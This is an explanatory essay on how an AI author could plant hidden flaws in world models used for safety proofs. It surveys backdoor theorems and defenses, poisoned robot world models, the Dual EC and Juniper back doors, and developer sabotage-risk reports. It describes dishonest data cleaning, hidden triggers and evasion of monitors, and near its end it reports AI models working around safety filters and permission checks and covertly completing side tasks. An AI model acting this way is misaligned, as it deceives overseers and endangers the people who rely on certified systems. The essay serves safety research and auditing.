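AI can already write scientific software on the scale that such models would need. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. When an AI rebuilds an existing program, people can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Cheng and colleagues could similarly check their models of software against recorded runs. A single recorded step that the model does not allow proves that the model isn't a sound over-approximation. A reservoir also produces records, but nobody can safely test how it behaves when a record-breaking flood coincides with a broken power line.

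The AI might also alter the records before anyone uses them to check the model. Dalrymple's thesis lists tasks for AI systems that help with modeling, such as reading physical parameters from spreadsheets and technical drawings, and proposing corrections that make data "consistent and plausible". A day on which both gates jammed might look like an entry error, so a dishonest AI could correct it and then write a model with independent gates that fits the cleaned data. Auditors should compare models with the raw logs and examine every deletion.

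In fields such as epidemiology and climate science, where causes are often uncertain, Ammann expects that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could reveal that water leaves one part of a model and never arrives in the next, but not that the author has left a shared power line out of every part.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. They are mainly concerned with models learned from data. Such a model can look flawless and still be wrong, and every certification that relies on it then inherits the error. Readable models have the same problem, but auditors can at least trace a conclusion back to the line that produced it.

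### Whether people can understand the whole model

Dalrymple's early plan relied on the hope that a group of people could fully understand a world model detailed enough to protect humanity, the way people collectively understand existing science. His 2024 thesis still requires teams of people to audit the model, because the whole certification depends on it.

An expert could probably read even a large model. At 100 lines an hour, 200,000 lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of work. Finding connections that the model omits would take much longer. A model with 500 components has 124,750 pairs, and any pair might share a cause of failure. At ten minutes per pair, checking them all would take one person about 20,800 hours, or more than ten years, and checking groups of three would add to that.

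Dividing the model into modules reduces the work, because experts can skip pairs that have no plausible connection. But some of the most important connections run between modules. Dalrymple wants models from different fields to fit together so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes demand in a power-grid model. A saboteur has good reason to put a flaw in a connection between modules, because a hydrologist might approve the gates and an electrical engineer the power line, each assuming that the other had checked how the two connect.

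Dalrymple warns in a footnote that even a fully transparent model can encode bias in its parameters and structure "in hard-to-notice ways". The warning is about social bias in fields such as crime, but it applies just as well to a model whose author has biased it toward approving a controller.

Critics doubt that the approach can work at a useful scale. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be tight enough to be useful.

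Dickson adds that no engineered system in the physical world has the kind of guarantee that proponents want. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars landing, but only against errors in the software itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. She also points out that simple models can be good enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most people. However, as Ammann acknowledges, nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the example doesn't show that a simple model can support a guarantee. For such cases she relies on monitoring during operation to detect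 when reality departs from the model.

Much of the dispute is about scope. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood fields, such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proponents use such closed fields to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important. A model that experts can audit in full seems achievable for a single dam, though the verdict may still depend on a value of β that local records cannot settle. The critics have the better case when an AI deals with a whole economy, until someone demonstrates a model that is both sound and precise enough to allow anything useful.

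Ammann wants AI to assist human experts with world modeling, and the models to remain fully auditable. She doesn't want AI to take over the modeling completely, because that would expose people to its mistakes and possibly its scheming. Her approach would protect best against omissions if people also listed the cables, gates and other physical connections themselves.

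## Hidden triggers in learned components

In a readable world model, a reviewer can question the line that treats two gates as independent. A neural network instead computes its output from thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program has adjusted to fit examples. An expert can't check these weights one by one, because no single weight corresponds to a claim about the world.

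### Where neural networks enter a proof

A safety proof has a world model and a specification as its premises, and the scales of Dalrymple and colleagues allow neural networks in both. The world model may include a trained simulator, and a network may link a word in the specification to the physical world. Developers use networks for such links because nobody knows how to write a formula for "person" or "harm".

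Suppose the dam's specification forbids large releases while anyone is on the riverbank below. A network C classifies each camera image x, with C(x) = 1 if it detects a person and 0 if it doesn't. The proof counts a person as present exactly when C(x) = 1. If some pattern of light on the water makes C output 0 when people are in plain view, the controller can open both gates and still meet the specification. The world model might contain a second network, which predicts inflow from radar images of rain.

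A backdoor is a hidden change to a network that alters its behavior only on inputs with a certain trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a backdoor can be cryptographically hard to detect, and give this as a reason not to rely on tests of the acting system. The same problem arises for a network inside the world model or the specification.

### What "undetectable" means

The main theorems are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The network does well on applications that the bank held back for testing. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

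The theorems compare this network with one trained honestly. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the two apart. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result depends on what the buyer may inspect.

A buyer with *query access* can submit inputs and see the answers, but cannot look inside the network. A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any network that is undetectable to such a buyer. No efficient procedure using only queries can find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ.

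This result relies on digital signatures, which can confirm, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. The maker signs the update with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing many others. If a network's trigger is a valid signature hidden in the input, only the holder of the secret key can set it off. Random testing will almost certainly miss the trigger if, say, only one input in 2¹²⁸ carries a valid signature. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as nearly all cryptography does.

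With *full access*, the buyer also sees the weights, the architecture and the training data. The signature construction is not designed to be undetectable to such a buyer, who might notice the part that checks signatures and reject the network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore give other constructions that remain undetectable with full access, but only for networks with a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one of these constructions, telling a tampered network from a clean one would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points) whose difficulty also protects modern encryption.

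Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended full-access undetectability to a class of deep networks. The weights of their backdoored networks follow almost the same probability distribution as those of honest networks, so even unlimited computing power would barely help a buyer tell them apart. The construction requires a first layer that is random, frozen during training, and much narrower than the input, and later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the network.

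These conditions exclude most large networks in use. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), other researchers have shown how to plant backdoors in arbitrary networks and language models, but their methods require a form of obfuscation that remains impractical. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can work out how it does its job.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

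*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that neutralize a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes any germs without first testing for them.

Their simplest example is a program that should add and subtract numbers modulo n, as on a clock with n hours, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user draws a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be correct even though the user never learns which inputs were bad.

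For a neural network, the defense aims to replace its answers with those of a "canonical" model, which comes from a process that the network's maker could not influence. This requires the network to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on labeled examples, and the true answers to follow a fairly simple pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for answers close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for some yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees.

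Suppose a network estimates inflow from 50 rain gauges, and the true relation is nearly linear. To check a suspicious set of readings, the defender picks two random sets that lie on a straight line with it, runs the network on those two, and extends the line through the results to estimate the inflow for the suspicious set. The defender repeats this and takes the median estimate. Corrupting the network's output for the suspicious readings has no effect, because the defender never uses that output. But extending the line magnifies small errors. The basic theorem needs the network to be 20n times as accurate as the final estimate, where n is the number of inputs. With 50 gauges, a network that is usually right to within 1 cubic meter per second guarantees a final estimate only to within 1,000 cubic meters per second. A refined version does better if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

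This defense works best on tasks that have little need for a network. For example, when inflow is nearly linear in the gauge readings, modelers can write the linear formula openly instead. They use a network to recognize people because no such formula exists for that task. The defense also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the true answers, so an AI that labels the test examples could undermine it.

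An earlier defense, in the 2022 paper, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the network's answers. This neutralizes triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Auditors could also leave the network as it is and check each input before acting on the answer. The undetectability theorems don't rule this out, because they concern an inspection of the network before any particular input arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this kind of defense at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. They describe it as a game:

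1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and a clean function f that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f at x* but may differ on no more than a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time if ε, the fraction of inputs the trigger affects, is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts d for a neural network close to its number of parameters. In a network with a million parameters, this defender can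 therefore recognize triggers that affect far fewer than one input in a million.

The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect network's own answers. The samples are likely to miss the rare inputs where f* differs from f, so the new models learn to imitate f. The defender rejects a new input if most of these models disagree with the suspect network about it.

This strategy can take far too long to run. Efficient defense is possible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. For general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and obfuscation exist.

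Decision trees are encouraging because the defender only has to look at the path an input takes. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 tests deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep endpoint, so the defender can reject any input that reaches one. Nobody has a comparable defense for large neural networks.

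The main limit is that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender could in general do no better than guess, because the attacker could take two equally ordinary functions and pick an input where they differ. An AI that plants a flaw chooses its own trigger. ARC recognizes a similar problem for an AI that behaves well only during training. Its trigger would depend on its own reasoning, and a newly trained model might develop the same behavior. ARC sees more hope in using information about how a network was produced. In its impossibility proof, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger. Auditors of an AI-built component should therefore demand a full record of its training.

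### What an AI author controls

The attackers in these theorems can determine the finished weights, but an AI that helps build a world model may control only the labels, images, training code or choice of architecture.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who controls only the labels cannot hide a trigger cryptographically. If training on labeled examples can install a trigger rule, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training to recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

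But the defender needs examples that set off the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply them. Such examples usually come from deliberate attacks by testers or from investigations after an incident. The auditors of a new dam controller may have none until the first accident.

An AI that writes the training code is closer to the dishonest trainer in the 2022 theorems, because it could control the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply these numbers. Auditors who rerun training with their own random numbers would prevent the AI from using them to hide a backdoor, though for a large network this takes as much computation as the original training. Auditors should also ask why an architecture has a frozen random layer. New random numbers don't help if the backdoor is in the data. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning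 Pipelines* (2026) describes attacks that manipulate a world model through images alone and pass a backdoor on to the robot controller that learns from that model.

### Backdoors in learned world models

A saboteur doesn't need a cryptographic guarantee if its backdoor passes the checks people actually run. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robots. They poisoned world models, then built controllers on them using only clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. The table shows how often controllers that plan with the world model completed each of four tasks.

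| Task | Clean model | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 81% | 78% | 11% |
| Moving between rooms | 88% | 87% | 29% |
| Pushing an object | 90% | 82% | 1% |
| Handling a cube | 72% | 67% | 25% |

The trigger, a red patch in the camera image, steered the controllers toward an action the attacker had chosen. In a second set of experiments, controllers learned from futures that the world model predicted. Two of them took the attacker's action at every step while the patch was visible. Controllers built on clean models largely ignored the patch.

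Riaño and colleagues compared four poisoned models with seven clean ones on prediction accuracy and similar measures. Three of the poisoned models fell within the normal range, and the fourth fell outside it. Moderate retraining on clean data weakened the backdoor in the planning controllers but did not restore their performance when the trigger appeared. The same approach left the attacker in full control of a simulated walking robot. Very aggressive retraining removed the robot's backdoor but lowered its normal score by about 30%.

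One detector recognized triggered images perfectly but did no better than chance after the researchers changed the attack to evade it. Even a perfect detector would not give the controller a correct action to take. This is a serious problem at a dam, because a spillway gate has no position that is always safe. The controller can compare the model's prediction with what happens next, but only after taking the first wrong action.

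In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a magenta sphere in the simulated scene as the trigger. Their poisoned models kept at least 98.8% of clean performance in three kinds of agent. Some agents kept taking the attacker's action after the sphere had disappeared. On one task, the most effective defense they tried cut the performance loss from 50% to 28%, but the agent still took almost exactly the attacker's action while the sphere was visible.

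In both studies, the attackers had full control over the world model's training, and the tasks were small. The results are good evidence that ordinary acceptance tests can miss a backdoor in a learned world model. They don't show how well an AI that controls only part of the process could plant one.

### Bounds that cover every input

A proof about a network's answers to all possible inputs also covers the trigger, so nobody has to find it. Suppose hydrologists write a readable formula L(x) for the lowest inflow that is plausible given the radar image x, and the network predicts N(x). The verifier then tries to prove that

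N(x) ≥ L(x) for every possible image x.

If it succeeds, no trigger can make the network predict less water than L(x), however well its author hid it.

Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. Many networks consist of units that switch on or off depending on the input. With 300 units, there are 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A verifier can treat many combinations together, but the resulting bound may be too loose to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification is often difficult even for fairly simple programs, and hope that progress in automated theorem proving will help.

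The 2022 theorems also limit what an efficient verifier can do. Suppose a training method always produces networks that small changes to the input cannot fool, but a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor. An efficient verifier must then approve honestly trained and backdoored networks at almost the same rate, so one that never approves a backdoored network will almost never approve an honestly trained one. Such a verifier is safe, but to get a network approved, developers would have to choose a kind that is easier to verify.

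For the inflow prediction, they can avoid the difficulty by using the larger of N(x) and L(x) in the world model. The bound then holds whatever the network predicts, and auditors only have to trust the readable formula.

This doesn't work for the network that detects people on the riverbank. To prove its answers correct, the verifier would need a separate definition of what counts as a person in an image, and the developers used a network because they didn't have one. A proof could show that small changes to an image never change the answer, but not that the answer is right. It may be safer to fence off the riverbank and write a specification that doesn't depend on recognizing people.

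## How a suspect cryptographic standard passed review: the case of Dual EC

Two constants in a published standard may be enough for its author to plant a weakness that only the author can use, with nothing hidden in a neural network. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST recommended four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual EC DRBG (Dual EC), came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and intercepts those of others. Before publication, reviewers noticed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret key for predicting every user's random numbers. NIST published Dual EC anyway and kept it in the standard for years.

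### Two points and a hidden number

Encryption software uses a small amount of true randomness to generate a long series of numbers. Some become secret keys, and others are sent unencrypted, for example when a browser connects to a website. Anyone who can predict the secret numbers from the unencrypted ones can read the traffic.

Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b in arithmetic modulo a large prime. A fixed rule adds any two points to give a third, and sP means the sum of s copies of the point P. A computer can quickly calculate sP from s and P, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

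The standard specifies two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s and makes two calculations at each step, where x( ) means the first coordinate of a point:

Output: r = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

Next secret number: s′ = x(sP)

Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The attacker sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits to find the point sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, whose first coordinate is the generator's next secret number. The attacker can then calculate all later output.

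Such a number d always exists, as Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* (2007), because the number of points on the curve is prime. The risk is that someone knows it. An author can learn d by picking a secret number k and publishing Q = kP, since d is easy to calculate from k. Q looks equally random whether the author keeps k or discards it. But if the author derives Q from a public phrase with a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, even the author has no practical way to find d.

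A proof that a program correctly implements Dual EC would not reveal the back door, because the attack works on correct programs. The attack is also fast. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe tests on four encryption libraries in which they and others replaced the standard's points with a pair whose d they knew. A cluster of 16 processors recovered the generator's secret number in about two seconds for one library and about an hour for another.

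### From the first questions to withdrawal

In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, and anyone who knows that private key can use the back door. He added that there was another way to generate Q, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Bernstein and colleagues note that the other way would have made it much harder for Dual EC's authors to know the private key.

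By January 2005, two Certicom employees had worked out the attack, apparently without reporting it to the industry committee drafting a parallel standard. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft did report it to the committee that year. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to be eligible for certification. NIST then added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points. But the standard recommended against doing so, and products could be certified only if they used the NSA's points.

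In March 2006, the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen raised a separate objection by showing that Dual EC's output was measurably biased. Two researchers in Eindhoven strengthened the result in May. The obvious repair was to output far fewer bits at each step, which would also have closed the back door by leaving an attacker too many missing bits to guess. NIST published the standard in June without the repair.

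A March 2007 revision of the standard made the back door easier to use. In the first version, a program could mix extra input, such as the time, into the generator's secret number before each request, which often defeated the attack. The revision updated the secret number once more at the end of each request, and this made the attack work again. The official purpose of this update was to protect earlier random numbers if someone stole the secret number. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have given the same protection without making the attack work again.

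Dan Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack at a major cryptography conference in August 2007. By the end of the year, cryptographers considered Dual EC discredited, and the security expert Bruce Schneier had advised against using it under any circumstances. NIST replied to Schneier that it would not withdraw Dual EC because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers.

NIST's records showed that dozens of commercial products included Dual EC, and the company RSA Security had made it the default in a widely used library. On 5 September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which described an NSA program to weaken commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised the public to stop using Dual EC. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the library's default. NIST withdrew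 the algorithm in 2014.

### What is known about intent

The NSA supplied both the algorithm and the points, and people at NIST knew before publication that whoever generated the points could have kept a key. Nobody has published that key or shown that the NSA kept it. The case for a deliberate back door is therefore strong but circumstantial.

Outside experts who reviewed the affair for NIST differed in their conclusions about the NSA's role. Their individual reports accompany the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, and cited a leaked document that listed influencing standards among the program's goals. Steve Lipner of Microsoft wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had confirmed the allegations.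 Neither thought NIST had knowingly taken part.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow, and that other users were free to substitute their own points. This would explain why an agency might insist on a poor generator, but not why products with other points could not be certified, why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing another way to generate Q, or why it reportedly paid a company to make Dual EC the default.

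The NSA had once made a standard stronger with a change it didn't explain. In the 1970s, it helped redesign internal tables of the Data Encryption Standard, and many people suspected a trick. Academic researchers later discovered a new kind of attack and found that the changed tables resisted it. But the NSA had also argued for shortening the key to 56 bits, which weakened the standard, and Felten knew of no technical justification for that. Reviewers could not have used the lack of an explanation to tell which change was harmful.

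### Why the review failed and what NIST changed

Reviewers found the weakness in Dual EC more than once before publication. The process failed because NIST let the NSA, the party under suspicion, decide what to do about it. In Felten's judgment, either the bias or the possible back door should have been enough to remove Dual EC, but NIST deferred to the NSA on both.

NIST staff told experts from the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that the staff had asked themselves whether they believed there was a back door, when they should have asked whether a standard should include an algorithm that could have one. The answer to the first question depends on the author's character, and NIST trusted the NSA. Auditors can answer the second by reading the standard and noting that it doesn't explain where Q came from. The second question is also easier to act on, because auditors can ask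 it without accusing anyone.

Dual EC passed review partly because NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, and its overworked staff concentrated on the methods they understood. In a draft passage on the security of Dual EC, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". The review of the most suspect component therefore relied on advice from the NSA, which had supplied it.

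The origin of the text also mattered, because NIST adapted its standard from the draft of the industry committee, which included the NSA. Felten observed that such committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that seems harmless and has one determined supporter. NIST then took too much of the committee's draft for granted. Some companies had already implemented the draft, and the Defense Department was already using Dual EC, which gave NIST a reason to avoid changes.

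Felten suggested two repairs that would have worked whatever the NSA intended. NIST could have held a public ceremony to generate new points at random. It could also have passed the output through a one-way function, so that nobody could recover the secret number even with d. The second repair is better because it also protects users from a software vendor that chooses its own points and keeps the key.

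The full committee urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, involve outside experts, hold open competitions where appropriate, and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST had already begun to change. In February 2014, it published a draft of its first written description of how it develops cryptographic standards. It also told the experts that its standards would have to acknowledge all NSA contributions and authorship, which they had not always done. According to Felten, it had also hired a specialist in elliptic curves. US law still required NIST to consult the NSA, so the reforms depended on NIST's ability to judge the NSA's advice for itself.

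### The same weakness in Juniper's routers

In December 2015, the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in the operating system of its NetScreen routers. The code let an eavesdropper decrypt private connections. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, report that the intruder replaced only a few constants, including the point Q, and that everything else needed for eavesdropping was already in place.

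Juniper had chosen its own Q and never used the NSA's. In 2013 it stated that Dual EC only supplied starting values for a second generator, so no outsider would see Dual EC's raw output. But the loop that was supposed to run the second generator ran only while its counter was at most 31, and a subroutine set that counter to 32. In the default configuration, the second generator therefore never ran, and the routers sent out raw output from Dual EC.

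Other changes in the same 2008 release also helped attackers. The attack needs at least 26 bytes of output from a single step. The previous release sent 20 random bytes unencrypted at the start of a connection, as most devices on the internet did, but the new one sent 32. It also generated a stock of these values in advance, usually before generating the secret keys for the same connection. An eavesdropper who knew d could therefore often break a connection without seeing any other traffic.

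From 2008 on, anyone who knew the hidden number behind Juniper's Q could eavesdrop on the routers' traffic. Checkoway and colleagues do not know whether anyone did. A programmer could have made the loop error by accident, and preparing numbers in advance has an innocent use, since it speeds up connections. The intruder's purpose is clearer, because replacing Q is useful mainly to someone who knows the number behind the new one. Even if Juniper chose its original Q honestly, its design let an outsider eavesdrop by changing a few constants.

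### How many choices a constant can hide

An author may still be able to manipulate a constant that comes with an explanation. The NSA also generated the 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures, some of them by hashing a starting value, or seed. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but the seeds have no documented origin. According to Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, Jerry Solinas of the NSA is said to have made them in 1997 by hashing English sentences like "Jerry deserves a raise", and later to have forgotten the wording.

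Felten found no evidence that these curves are weak, but he explained how someone could have rigged them. Suppose the author secretly knows how to break one in a million of the curves that pass all public tests. The author can try seed after seed and publish one that leads to a breakable curve. Finding it takes a million acceptable curves on average. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the general formula. With N independent choices and a weakness that affects a fraction ε of them, the chance of finding at least one weak value is

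1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

If a weakness affects one in a million possible choices, an author who tries a million has a 63% chance of finding an affected one, and an author who tries three million has a 95% chance. Auditors who test at random for a rare trigger have the same odds, but the author can search in private and has to publish only the successful choice.

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues carried out such searches in *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015, first released in 2014). They had no secret weakness to exploit, so they used a harmless stand-in, a curve whose coefficient contained the characters BADA55. One search required a coefficient beginning with BADA55EC, which about one seed in 4.3 billion produces. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found a suitable seed within seven hours, and the resulting curve passed all the public tests.

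Designers try to rule out such searches with "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", which come from familiar constants such as π. Brainpool, a German consortium, derived its curves from the digits of π and e. But turning digits into a curve involves many small decisions, and Bernstein and colleagues counted the reasonable options for each.

| Decision | Options tried |
|---|---|
| Which constant to use, such as π, e or cos(1), or its reciprocal | about 34 |
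| Where to start reading its digits, and whether to round | about 3 |
| Which hash function to use | 10 |
| How large a counter to add, and where to put it | 9 |
| How long the input is, and in which order to store its bytes | 12 |
| How to derive the curve's two coefficients from one seed | 8 |

These options combine to give roughly a million procedures, each producing one curve, which is enough for a good chance of finding a one-in-a-million weakness. The team picked a procedure that started from cos(1) and produced a coefficient containing BADA55. Every step had a plausible justification, such as using the newest standard hash function at its highest security level. An author who also varied features such as the underlying prime could choose from more than a billion procedures.

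Bernstein and colleagues found that people who see one such procedure have great difficulty imagining the alternatives. They can check that cos(1) leads to the published curve, but they don't see the other constants and hash functions that its author tried and rejected. Removing the hash function and taking the first suitable curve in numerical order gives the author fewer choices, but the team still generated hundreds of thousands of curves by varying what counts as "first" and "suitable".

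Explaining how a standard's constants were chosen also protects nobody unless someone checks the explanation. When Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's published procedure, it did not produce most of Brainpool's published curves. A later document contained a procedure that did. The team found no public mention of the discrepancy, although the curves were created so that anyone could verify them.

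People can remove most of this freedom by agreeing on the procedure and then drawing the seed at random in public, and the same precaution would apply to an AI author. It works for a point on a curve because almost any point is suitable. But a gate's jam rate has a true value, which a random draw can't supply, so its author has to show where the number came from.

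## What current AI models do when they write or check safety work

Before developers let an AI model write a world model, they can put it through thousands of staged situations to see how it behaves, which NIST could not do with the NSA. They can also read the model's reasoning and search the logs of its daily work. In recent reports, leading developers describe models that break rules to finish a task, but they have found little sign of models with hidden aims. However, the newest models are better at acting unnoticed and more likely to suspect a test, which makes the reassuring results harder to rely on.

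### How developers rate the risk

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began publishing sabotage assessments in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a misaligned model would act on its own and substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August 2026 because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic has kept that rating for the two generations of models it has released since.

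A safety proof requires a number for the chance of sabotage, because a word like "low" is too vague. The dam's specification allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose there were a 1 in 1,000 chance, which most people would call low, that whoever wrote the world model had planted a flaw that would make the dam overflow within a year. If review caught such flaws half the time, the remaining risk would be 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

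Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) rested on three main claims: experience with earlier models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect dangerous aims, tests had found no coherent dangerous aims, and the model could not undermine those tests. The third claim relied partly on the model being unreliable on complex tasks, so it gets weaker as models improve. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version and found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

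According to NDTV (2026), Anthropic also expected narrowly targeted bad behavior, such as a backdoor created by poisoning the training data, to be especially hard to catch. An AI that planted a flaw in one clause of one world model and otherwise behaved well would be about as narrow a target as auditors could face.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the tests Anthropic ran before releasing the model in September. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviors occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found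 no deliberate underperformance, openly malicious acts or long-term strategic deception.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't routinely sabotage its work. It is weaker evidence about an AI author that commits sabotage only once, in the file that matters most, because a single flaw would hardly change the rate even if the monitor noticed it. Anthropic also acknowledges that outside testers, not its own tests, caught the recent incidents. It considers its automated behavior tests limited in their coverage of very long tasks and of tasks shared by several agents. Both limits would apply to writing a large world model with a fleet of agents, as ARIA envisages.

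Outside readers depend on what a developer chooses to reveal. In its April 2026 risk update for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld some passages from the public because they might help people misuse AI or reveal commercial information. It let its internal Stress-Testing Team read them and promised the same to some outside reviewers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring because it disclosed alarming facts that Anthropic could have withheld, provided that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst ones.

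A rating can also depend on where a developer sets a threshold. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic concluded that its use of AI did not yet double the pace of its AI progress, a threshold in its safety policy. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's own estimate was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, which doesn't rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic could at least estimate the effect on its research speed, but it has no comparable number for the chance of sabotage.

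### What a model can do unnoticed

Anthropic also measures whether a model could act covertly if it tried. In a test called LinuxArena, the model must complete a hidden side task during ordinary computer work while an AI monitor watches. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason in writing first, and in 22% when it could not. The remaining attempts include those in which the model failed to complete the side task.

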